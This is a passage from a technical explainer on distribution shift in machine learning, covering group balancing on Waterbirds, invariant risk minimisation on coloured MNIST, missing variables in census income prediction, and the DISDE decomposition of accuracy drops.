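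Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared the methods in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, trying 50 combinations of settings for each. Subsampling reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, against 87.6% for reweighting and 87.1% for group DRO. Without strong regularisation or early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO.

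ERM reached 85.5% in the same comparison, up from 60.0% in the original experiment. Much of the apparent advantage of other methods therefore depends on how well researchers tune ERM. *Contextures* (2025) describes a large study of other datasets that also found reweighting had looked better than ERM in earlier work because the ERM baseline was poorly tuned.

Discarding data can also hurt performance. On MultiNLI, subsampling reached 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious words occur in too few of its sentences to justify losing so much data.

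Worst-group accuracy also depends on which images are kept. *Mind the Tail* (2026) selected small subsets of Waterbirds and found that controlling the group proportions raised worst-group accuracy from 52.3% to 63.7%. With the same number of images from each group, choosing easy ones gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%.

### Retraining only the last layer

Subsampling the whole training set wastes images that could teach a network what birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues instead first train a network by ERM on all the data. They then replace its last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a prediction, with a new one fitted on a small set with equal group sizes. They fit this layer by logistic regression, with a penalty that removes irrelevant features.

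The method can work only if the ERM network has learned to recognise both birds and backgrounds. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues placed the test birds on plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of the ordinary ERM network rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a network trained on data with no birds on the wrong background reached 94%. Both networks were pretrained on ImageNet, where they could have learned about birds.

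The authors therefore also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves, an easy but spurious digit and a harder picture that determined the label. A new last layer could recover the harder feature almost fully when 95% or 99% of the digits matched the label, but not when all of them matched and the harder feature was a car or a truck.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Chaudhuri and colleagues found similar gains when they retrained the last layer on balanced data, from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA.

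Part of the gain on Waterbirds may come from extra data. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on the validation set, in which half the waterbirds are on land. Given how the dataset was built, there should be roughly 140 such images, compared with 56 in the training set. Using held-out images also matters because the network may already have memorised the exceptions in its training set. They report that retraining the last layer on the training images works considerably worse.

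The result also depends on the first stage, in which the network learns its features. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) applied group DRO to the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had learned its features in a deliberately simple way. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 65.4%. The published figure for group DRO on the whole network is 91.4%, but the two evaluations used different test data.

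### Which group labels each method needs

To label the groups, someone has to know that the background matters and record it for each image. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts methods by whether they need group labels for the training data, only for the validation data, or not at all. Just Train Twice needs them only for validation. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the images that the first got wrong.

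| Method | Group labels in training data | Group labels in validation data | Worst-group accuracy, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues | Worst-group accuracy, Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Optional, for tuning | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Just Train Twice | No | For tuning | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | For tuning | 87.6% | – |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | For tuning | 89.1% | 89.1% |
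| Group DRO | Yes | For tuning | 87.1% | 91.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | No | For tuning and for fitting the last layer | – | 92.9% |

Group labels in the validation data matter a great deal because they allow settings to be chosen by worst-group accuracy. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy over the four datasets fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. The published figures also benefit from a validation set with balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues warned in 2019 that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set.

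None of the balancing methods can give weight to a group with no examples. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests on a version of Waterbirds whose training set has no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. It leaves out last-layer retraining because earlier work had shown that that method fails without minority examples. The paper's method starts from models trained on both images and text, and uses the structure of their features to remove the influence of the background. Its worst-group accuracy stayed above 90% on this version.

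## Coloured digits: one correlation with different causes

More photographs with the same mix of backgrounds would have helped the Waterbirds networks, but ERM can produce a model that relies on a spurious feature even with unlimited data. The standard example is coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019).

In this dataset, the handwritten digits 0 to 4 start with label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 with label 1, and then a random quarter of the labels are flipped. The shape of a digit therefore agrees with its final label 75% of the time. Each image is also coloured red or green. The colour matches the final label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

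Suppose the shape of an image points to label 1 and its colour to label 0. Shape favours label 1 by 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. In the merged training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, so it favours label 0 by 85 to 15, or 5.7 to 1. The errors of shape and colour are independent for a given label, so dividing the second ratio by the first gives odds of 1.9 to 1 in favour of the colour's label. The best source predictor therefore always follows colour, and is right 85% of the time on the source and 10% of the time in the test environment. More source data only brings ERM closer to this rule.

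Arjovsky and colleagues compared ERM with their own method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), using a small neural network:

| | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Always following shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

No rule can exceed 85% accuracy on new images from the training environments, so the ERM network must have memorised some flipped labels to reach 87.4%.

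This is conditional shift. When shape points to 1 and colour to 0, the probability of label 1 is 0.43 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other and 0.96 in the test environment. Predicting the opposite of what the colour indicates gives the lowest test error and is right 90% of the time. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so its target regret is 15 points. But nothing in the training data suggests that the correlation between colour and label will reverse. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore look for the model with the lowest worst-case error over a large set of possible environments. If that set includes one where colour is random, no rule can guarantee more than 75% accuracy, and the shape rule achieves this in every environment.

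### Invariant risk minimisation

Unlike pooled ERM, IRM takes into account which environment each image came from. It searches for a representation Φ, a function of the input, for which the same classifier is best in every environment. With squared error or the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the average label given Φ(X) must be the same in every environment. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) expresses the condition as a conditional independence, meaning that once Φ(X) is known, the environment provides no further information about the label.

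We can check this condition for four representations of a coloured digit:

| What Φ keeps | Probability compared | 80% environment | 90% environment | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Label agrees with colour | 0.80 | 0.90 | No |
| Shape and colour | Label agrees with shape when the two conflict | 0.43 | 0.25 | No |
| Shape | Label agrees with shape | 0.75 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Nothing | Label is 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |

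Keeping nothing satisfies the condition but is useless for prediction. IRM therefore minimises the error among the invariant options. With R_e for the risk in environment e and w for the classifier applied to Φ, the problem is

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), provided that w has the lowest risk of any classifier on Φ in every environment e.

This selects shape. The problem is hard to solve for a neural network, because checking the condition for a single Φ requires a separate minimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a simpler version in practice. Φ outputs the score itself, and the classifier only multiplies this score by a number w, which they fix at 1. If 1 is the best multiplier in an environment, a tiny change in w leaves the risk there almost unchanged, so the derivative of the risk with respect to w is zero. The practical algorithm penalises the squared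 derivative:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

For example, if the labels are +1 and −1 and the loss is half the squared error, a score that follows colour should be ±0.6 in the 80% environment and ±0.8 in the 90% environment. At the compromise of ±0.7, the derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is 0.0049λ in each environment. A score of ±0.5 that follows shape has a derivative of zero in both. The colour score has the lower average loss, 0.255 against 0.375, so the shape score has the lower total of loss and penalty only if λ is above about 25. At λ = 0 the method is ordinary ERM.

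Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models. They assume that the inputs are a linear mixture of stable features, which determine the label up to noise, and other features that can have any relation to the label. If a representation keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs and is invariant across roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, it is invariant across all environments. With 100 inputs and r = 50, the guarantee requires about 52 environments. Two were enough for the coloured digits, but the paper has no theorem for nonlinear models.

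The 66.9% in the table also depended on favourable tuning. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the original paper used the test environment to select IRM's settings but not ERM's. When they drew the settings at random, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But selecting the IRM model with the best training objective would have given a higher test loss than always giving a score of zero.

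### Four causes of the correlation

In the original task, the label influences the colour. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, asked whether IRM would still beat ERM if the correlation had a different cause. They compared four versions:

- **Selection.** Shape alone determines the label, without any flips, and each image gets a random colour. The researchers then keep most images whose colour matches the label and discard most of the others. In the test environment they do the reverse. Colour and label have no causal connection and are correlated only because of which images remain.
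- **Confounder.** A quarter of the labels are flipped, and the flip also influences the colour. Most images with a flipped label are green and most others are red. The flip is therefore a common cause of label and colour.
- **Effect of the label.** This is the original task, in which shape and a random flip determine the label, and the label influences the colour.
- **Both.** Colour depends on the label in 80% of images and on the flip in the other 20%.

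In every version, the rule that generates the colours holds 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% in the test environment. The table below shows test accuracy with 60,000 training images. The last two columns are calculated for a model that reads every digit correctly.

| Source of the correlation | ERM | IRM | Best source rule | Best invariant rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
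| Selection | 91.9% | 90.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Confounder | 32.4% | 55.1% | 10% | 75% |
| Effect of the label | 28.0% | 67.2% | 10% | 75% |
| Both | 40.3% | 67.2% | 42.5% | 75% |

Ahuja and colleagues chose λ from values between 10,000 and 100,000 without using the test environment, so their results avoid that flaw of the original experiment. They kept the original network and the original schedule for switching on the penalty.

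In the confounder version, colour helps predict the label only in combination with shape, because flips are equally common for both labels. A green image probably has a flipped label, so the best rule on the source data is to predict the label the shape indicates for red digits and the opposite label for green ones. IRM did much better than ERM but only slightly better than guessing. The paper suggests that correlations caused by a confounder are harder to remove and may require more data.

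ERM is more accurate in the "both" version because the best source rule uses colour for the digits 0 to 4 and shape for the digits 5 to 9. For the low digits, the label is 1 exactly when it has been flipped, so colour agrees with the label 85% of the time whether it depends on the label or on the flip. For the high digits, the two influences oppose each other and colour agrees with the label only 71% of the time, which makes it less reliable than shape. In the test environment, the rule is right for 10% of the low digits and 75% of the high ones, an average of 42.5%.

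In the selection version, both ERM and IRM did badly with little data. ERM's error was 47% with 1,000 images and 8% with 60,000, and the method with the lower error changed several times as the dataset grew. In the original version, ERM's error was 78% with 1,000 images and still 72% with 60,000. IRM was no better than ERM in any of the three conditional-shift versions with 5,000 images or fewer, and did better only with 10,000 or more.

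The selection version also differs from the others in having no flipped labels. If the researchers had flipped a quarter of the labels before selecting images, the data would have had the same distribution as in the original task. Colour would agree with the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, regardless of shape, and ERM would fail. If the original task had no flipped labels, shape would determine the label, as the bird does in Waterbirds, and ERM could transfer given enough data. The cause of the correlation therefore affects ERM only through its effect on P(Y|X), which selection keeps fixed here because the labels are free of noise.

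Colour can also be a cause of the label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a version of coloured MNIST in which colour directly affects the label, but by a different amount in each environment. Discarding colour then removes useful information, because a model given the environment could account for colour's effect.

### How much data each method needs

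Ahuja and colleagues also compare the methods in theory. As in the basic guarantee for ERM, K is the number of candidate models and δ the tolerated failure probability. Let ν be the tolerated excess risk on the source, and let ε be the largest value of IRM's penalty term that we accept, since sampling noise keeps it from being exactly zero. L and L′ are upper limits on the loss and on its derivative with respect to w. The following sample sizes are sufficient:

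| | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | (8L²/ν²) · ln(2K/δ) | The larger of (8L²/ν²) · ln(4K/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2/δ) |
| Confounder or effect of the label | No sample size is sufficient | (16L′⁴/ε²) · ln(2K/δ) |

Under covariate shift, both methods converge to the same model. When the model class is large, the first of the two terms in IRM's upper bound on the data required is the larger one, and it differs from ERM's bound only by a factor of two inside the logarithm. With 1,000 models and δ = 0.05, this factor raises the bound by about 7%. Similar upper bounds don't prove that the two methods perform equally well, but they are consistent with the experiment, which had no clear winner.

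With a confounder or an effect of the label among the inputs, ERM's model relies on the spurious feature, however much data it is trained on. IRM's parameters come within a distance of √ε of the invariant model's. The required sample grows as 1/ε², so halving this distance requires 16 times as much data.

The theorem for IRM assumes that the label is a linear or polynomial function of the stable features, plus noise. Even in the linear case, it also requires at least as many environments as input dimensions. The coloured digits in the original experiment have 392 input dimensions, from 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, but only two training environments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain IRM's success on them.

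ERM's bias can also be too small to matter. Ahuja and colleagues ran a regression experiment with ten inputs and a confounder. With 50 examples, the squared error of the estimated coefficients was 1.48 for ERM and 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, it was 0.07 for both.

Both papers suggest that many image datasets resemble the selection version, because annotators label the image they see and usually agree. This may be one reason ERM performs well compared with IRM on image benchmarks. Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to be more useful when the label comes from a source other than the image, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray.

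### Too few environments

IRM discards only features whose relation to the label varies between training environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, creates this variation by making the spurious correlation stronger in some training environments than in others. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two colours, and one design used them in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. If the two labels had no colours in common, colour identified the label in both environments, so IRM would not discard it.

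When there are several spurious features, IRM can keep a combination of them even if each one varies between environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies a model in which the label shifts the average of every feature. The shift is the same in every environment for stable features but depends on the environment for spurious ones. Suppose there are two spurious features, colour and line thickness, with equal noise. In one environment the label shifts colour by 1 and thickness by 2, and in the other it shifts colour by 2 and thickness by 1. Their sum shifts by 3 in both environments, so the same weight on the sum is optimal in both. IRM will keep the sum because it lowers the training error. In a new environment with shifts of −1 and −2, the sum shifts by −3, so the learned weight favours the wrong label.

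A third training environment with shifts of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would shift by only 2. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear models and apart from degenerate cases, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if and only if there are more environments than spurious features. They expect images to have far more spurious features than any dataset has environments.

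Coloured MNIST meets their condition, since it has two environments and one spurious feature. Kamath and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result for other problems. If the input has finitely many possible values, and their probabilities vary smoothly with the environment in a precise sense, then almost any two environments are enough for the full version of IRM. The two results are compatible. With continuous features, one can adjust the weights on colour and thickness until their combination happens to be equally predictive in both environments. Such a coincidence is unlikely when the input has finitely many values, because they can be grouped in only finitely many ways.

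Rosenfeld and colleagues raise a more severe objection for nonlinear models. They construct a predictor that uses only stable features near the training data and all features everywhere else. It matches the ideal predictor on all but a tiny share of the training data, and its penalty is almost zero. In an environment far enough from the training data, it behaves like ERM on nearly every input. If the spurious correlations there are strongly reversed, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

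The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kamath and colleagues reply that the construction also relies on environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can recognise the training environments. The environments in Coloured MNIST do overlap, because red and green versions of every digit occur in all three. The objection is stronger when one environment consists of photographs of birds and another of sketches, which Ahuja and colleagues give as an example where IRM may offer no advantage.

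### What the practical penalty misses

Even with enough environments and unlimited data, the practical version of IRM can select the wrong model. Kamath and colleagues reduce each image to two labels, one suggested by its shape and the other by its colour. The shape label matches the true label 90% of the time. The colour label matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment. The table shows the score that each method gives to the shape label, and the resulting loss.

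| | Score if colour agrees with shape | Score if colour disagrees | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version depends on colour more than ERM does. Its penalty measures only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would reduce the loss. In both training environments, the model's score is slightly too high when colour and shape agree and too low when they disagree. These errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to that number, so the penalty is zero. Adding environments doesn't help, because the same two scores make the derivative zero however reliable colour is.

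All three models still choose labels by shape, so each is right 90% of the time in every environment, but their confidence estimates are worse. In the original task, where colour is more reliable than shape, the practical version finds the same predictor as full IRM with unlimited data. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with the new proportions, IRM's test loss was about the same as ERM's, not higher.

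Because of sampling noise, even shape is not exactly invariant in a finite sample. It may agree with the label 75.5% of the time in one environment and 74.5% in another. In one such example, requiring a derivative of exactly zero left only the model that always outputs zero. A moderate λ avoids this, as does the tolerance ε that Ahuja and colleagues introduced, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

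Full IRM can also fail when there are several invariant predictors. In another example from the same paper, two features each have a stable relation to the label. One predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. IRM selects the other, which has a slightly lower loss in all the training environments but a higher loss in others.

### When training environments differ more

Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that ERM itself approaches an invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough. They trained ERM on coloured MNIST with two environments, in which colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time. When they changed these rates to 90% and 50%, test accuracy rose from 28.3% to 49.5%. The second model also relied less on colour. Swapping the colours of images from the 90% environment changed its accuracy by 33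 points, compared with 55 for the first model.

But the change also lowered colour's agreement with the label in the merged data from 85% to 70%, below the 75% for shape. The best rule for the source data therefore switches from colour to shape, and this switch alone could explain the improvement.

A comparison that Zheng and Teng did not run would separate the two explanations. Suppose colour agrees with the label 100% of the time in one environment and 70% in another of equal size. The environments now differ more than in the original task, but the merged data have the same distribution as before. Pooled ERM uses only the merged data, so it would still predict from colour. If colour instead agreed 70% of the time in both environments, they would not differ at all, and ERM with enough data would predict from shape. In this task, then, ERM benefits from making colour less reliable, not from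 making the environments differ more.

The same problem affects their regression experiment, where the spurious feature equals the label plus noise. The noise variance ranged from 1 to 3 in one dataset and from 1 to 30 in the other. ERM relied less on the spurious feature in the second dataset, but that feature was also much noisier on average.

Zheng and Teng also present theorems meant to limit the error when environments differ more. The theorems rest on Fano's lemma, which gives a lower bound on the error of any method, not an upper bound. They are also stated for "any estimate", which would include one that ignores the data, and more variation between environments cannot make such an estimate accurate.

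IRM can benefit from larger differences between environments because its training uses the environment label of each image. In Zheng and Teng's experiments, its test accuracy rose from 15.2% to 57.4%, but this result has the same ambiguity as the one for ERM, since colour became less reliable as well as more variable. In simulations from *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM and IRM also both improved as the environments became more diverse, and IRM gained more in worst-group accuracy.

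The 15.2% is also far below the 67.2% that Ahuja and colleagues reported for the same proportions. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) likewise found that IRM was less accurate than ERM, which reached 27.2% with 5,000 images per environment. It attributes this to IRM enforcing the wrong kind of invariance when the label causes the colour. That explanation is doubtful for the original task, where the shape rule satisfies IRM's condition exactly. Small samples and training settings are more likely reasons, since Ahuja and colleagues' IRM model also reached only 40% accuracy with 10,000 images.

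## Missing variables: predicting income in California and Puerto Rico

ERM failed on the coloured digits because it used an input that it should have ignored. It can also fail because an input is missing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) give an example from US census data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on data from 20,000 people in California. The model used nine features, including education, occupation and working hours, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

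The model was right for 81.4% of people in California but only 71.8% in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues give the drop as 10.3 points, slightly more than the difference between these two figures, and attribute 89% of it to a change in P(Y|X). When they added how well a person speaks English as a feature, the drop shrank to about two points.

### How a missing variable changes P(Y|X)

Let C be a variable that affects the label but is not in the data. Averaging over its values gives

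P(Y|X) = Σ_c P(Y|X, C = c) · P(C = c|X).

Even if the first factor is the same everywhere, P(Y|X) can change when the second does. Suppose C is either 1 or 0. Among people with the same recorded inputs, let a be the probability of a high income if C = 1, b the probability if C = 0, and π the share of people with C = 1. The probability of a high income given X is then b + (a − b)π, and between source and target it changes by

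(a − b)(π_T − π_S).

A missing variable is therefore harmless if it doesn't affect the label (a = b). It is also harmless if it is equally common in both places among people with the same inputs, even if its overall frequency differs.

Suppose that in both California and Puerto Rico, 70% of managers with a degree earn more than $50,000 if they speak English well, and 30% do if they don't. These percentages and the shares of good English speakers below are invented.

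| Managers with a degree | California | Puerto Rico |
|---|---|---|
| Share who speak English well | 95% | 30% |
| Share who earn more than $50,000 | 68% | 42% |
| Error of always predicting "more" | 32% | 58% |
| Lowest error without knowing their English | 32% | 42% |
| Lowest error when their English is known | 30% | 30% |

The type of shift depends on which variables the data include. Without the English column, this is conditional shift, and the rule that ERM learns in California has a target regret of 16 points. Adding the column makes it covariate shift, because P(Y|X, C) is the same in both places and only the mix of people differs. ERM then transfers if the Californian data include enough managers with poor English.

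In this example, knowing a manager's English proficiency lowers the error in California by only two percentage points, so someone who chose features by how much they improve predictions there might well leave it out. The feature also made little difference in the real case, where accuracy in California was 81.5% with it and almost the same without it.

Recording more variables does not always help. For the coloured digits, P(label | shape) was stable, and adding colour created the conditional shift because P(label | shape, colour) changed.

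### Dividing the drop into parts

The 89% comes from a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) introduced in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. For a fixed model, let R_S(x) and R_T(x) be its expected loss at input x in the source and in the target. We can compare the two only at inputs that occur in both places. DISDE therefore uses a shared input distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

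s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the source and target probabilities of x. The method then goes from source to target in three steps:

1. Keep the source's P(Y|X) and change the inputs from the source distribution to the shared one.
2. Keep the shared inputs and change to the target's P(Y|X).
3. Keep the target's P(Y|X) and change the inputs from the shared distribution to the target one.

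Writing E_p, E_s and E_q for averages over the source, shared and target inputs, the changes in loss add up to the whole difference:

target risk − source risk = (E_s[R_S] − E_p[R_S]) + E_s[R_T − R_S] + (E_q[R_T] − E_s[R_T]).

The middle term is the part that DISDE attributes to a change in P(Y|X).

Nobody can sample from the shared distribution directly, so DISDE reweights the source and target examples. As with importance weights, it trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier sees equal numbers of both, each source example gets a weight equal to its predicted probability of coming from the target, and each target example gets its predicted probability of coming from the source. These weights never exceed one, whereas importance weights can grow without limit. DISDE also needs labelled target examples to measure the model's loss there, but evaluating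 a model usually takes far fewer examples than training one.

We can apply the three steps to the rule "cough means flu" and the three flu targets from the start:

| Target | Source error | Step 1: inputs | Step 2: relation | Step 3: inputs | Target error | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 16% | +3.5 | 0 | +5.5 | 25% | 0 |
| Label shift | 16% | −1.3 | −0.9 | −2.2 | 11.5% | 6.5 |
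| Conditional shift | 16% | 0 | +14 | 0 | 30% | 8 |

DISDE correctly attributes the nine-point change in error on the first target to the inputs, and the fourteen-point change on the third to the relation between inputs and label. But it decomposes the change in error rather than the target regret, so a large term does not necessarily mean that there is anything to fix. On the label-shift target, every term is negative even though there is regret.

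Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. They predicted employment in West Virginia and Maryland after removing education from the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education, and education affects employment. A model trained in West Virginia was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in P(Y|X), with a standard error of about one point, and 2.1 points to a change in the inputs. When they put education back, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

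In another test, they trained only on people aged up to 25 and applied the model to the general population. DISDE attributed 17.2 of the 17.4 points lost to the third step, which suggests collecting data on older people. Doing so raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. In a milder version, the training data over-represented young people but also included older people. Reweighting those data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The original drop was only 7.5 points, so target regret exceeded it.

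The age test also shows a limit of DISDE: because the source has no older people, the method cannot compare how their features relate to employment in the source and the target. It assigns all of the extra loss on them to the inputs, so its estimate of almost zero for P(Y|X) applies only to younger people. If source and target have no inputs in common, the decomposition is undefined. Cai and colleagues add that the division between steps 1 and 3 is partly arbitrary and that the shared distribution could be defined differently, though doing so changed their conclusions little.

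A model can also create a missing variable by discarding information. Cai and colleagues examined a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which learns features that make source and target hard to tell apart. It classified land use in satellite images, with images from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. For a network trained by ERM, DISDE attributed almost none of the 7.4-point drop to a changed relation between the learned features and the label. For DANN, it attributed 5.3 of 7.0 points to such a change. DANN probably made source and target look alike by removing information that the label depends on, and it was no more accurate on the target than ERM.

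### Finding the missing variable

To find where P(Y|X) differed most, Liu and colleagues trained one model on Californian data and another on Puerto Rican data, with both datasets reweighted to the shared distribution. They then fitted a small decision tree to the absolute difference between the two models' predictions. Each leaf of the tree is a group of people defined by a few rules. The largest differences were among college-educated people who worked about 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

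They used this group to decide which target labels to collect. They added 250 labelled examples from Puerto Rico to the training data, drawn either at random from the whole population or only from this group. The examples from this group helped more with all five learning methods they tried. They call the result preliminary. The comparison also doesn't count the labelled target data needed to find the group. They had 4,000 examples from after deployment, so a user who could collect only 250 labels would have to find the group with far less data.

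Many of this group's jobs require communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish, which suggested that English proficiency was a missing variable. Liu and colleagues added it from the census database, and target accuracy improved substantially for all 22 algorithms in the study.

This doesn't prove that language explains the difference. If pay were lower throughout Puerto Rico, so that everyone's odds of earning over $50,000 were a quarter of what they would be in California, a probability of 0.70 would fall to 0.37, and one of 0.02 would fall to 0.005. The search would then pick out well-educated full-time workers even if language played no part. Including English proficiency could still improve the predictions, because poor English identifies many Puerto Ricans and presumably goes with lower incomes in California too. Comparing fluent English speakers with the same education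 and occupation in the two places would test the language explanation. If it is right, they should be about equally likely to earn over $50,000.

Adding English proficiency helped when the target was Puerto Rico, but not when it was South Dakota. By the formula above, this could be because comparable people in South Dakota and California speak English about equally well. Other missing variables, such as the local cost of living, may matter more for South Dakota.

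### How common conditional shift is

Liu and colleagues compared 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, on seven source-target pairs. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in target accuracy explained by a linear fit on source accuracy.

| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share from change in relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
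| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (artificial shift) | Californians, younger and older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

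In the artificial shift, 80% of the source came from the younger age group and 80% of the target from the older one. Models that did better on the source usually did better on the target too, as often happens in image classification. This correlation was much weaker for California and Puerto Rico.

This makes sense because under covariate shift, a more accurate estimate of P(Y|X) at some input is useful wherever that input occurs, while under conditional shift, learning the source relation more precisely can take a model further from the target relation. But the pattern is rough. The link was weakest for road accidents, where 60% of the drop came from the change in the relation, and fairly strong for taxi rides, where the entire drop came from that change.

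Across all their datasets, Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs with a drop of more than eight points. They report that changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause in 80% of these pairs in one passage, but 87% in another. The study's November 2024 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers five datasets and 60,000 combinations of methods and settings. Changes in P(Y|X) were still the most common kind of shift.

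These figures describe large drops, mostly between places and often with few recorded features, so they are not an estimate for all tabular datasets. Liu and colleagues also looked at five popular benchmarks, taking the largest demographic group as the source and the smallest as the target. XGBoost trained on the source group had an error on the target group only slightly above the lowest it could achieve there, so ERM came close to transferring.

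### Why robust training rarely helps

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) had no consistent advantage on these tables, although it prepares a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set and so might seem suited to an unseen target. In the original study, DRO methods were competitive on three of the seven pairs and did worse on the others. This may be partly because they were built on a neural network, while many of the competing methods used XGBoost.

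*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* finds that robust methods, including DRO, do no better than ordinary ones overall. The model class and the choice of settings affected DRO's performance more than the set of distributions it used or the size of that set. Namkoong's slide presentation on this work, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models. Using trees instead of a linear model or a neural network mattered far more than the choice of set, whose effect also varied with the outcome being predicted.

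One problem with DRO is that the worst distribution in its set may not resemble any real population. Namkoong reports that when tree-based models were trained on DRO's worst-case distribution, their accuracy improved in the worst of 50 target states, but their overall target accuracy fell a lot. In the income example, the relation changes mainly for educated office workers. DRO is run without that information, so it also guards against many changes that do not happen.

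Tree ensembles such as XGBoost had competitive target accuracy on six of the seven pairs in the original study. They lost about as much accuracy as other methods between source and target, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better.

Liu and colleagues compared several ways to choose hyperparameters for models trained on Californian data and applied to Puerto Rico. Three criteria that used only Californian data gave similar results, even though two of them were based on differences between subgroups. Choosing hyperparameters using labelled Puerto Rican data substantially improved both DRO and tree ensembles. A labelled sample from the target can therefore be useful even when it is too small to train a model.

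### Whether label frequencies matter more

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, emphasise label shift instead. They tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a diabetic patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Accuracy changed more when class frequencies differed more between source and target, with a correlation of about 0.7. The four tasks with the largest changes in class frequencies also had the largest drops in accuracy, from 11 to 34 points. The drop was not clearly related to the size of the change in P(Y|X).

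The two studies conflict less than they seem to. DISDE, as Liu and colleagues use it, has no separate term for label shift. Since label shift normally changes P(Y|X), some of its effect appears in the second step. A missing variable can also change the class frequencies, P(Y). In the invented example, the share of managers with high incomes falls from 68% to 42% although their recorded inputs are the same. A missing variable can therefore be the cause when accuracy drops and P(Y) changes.

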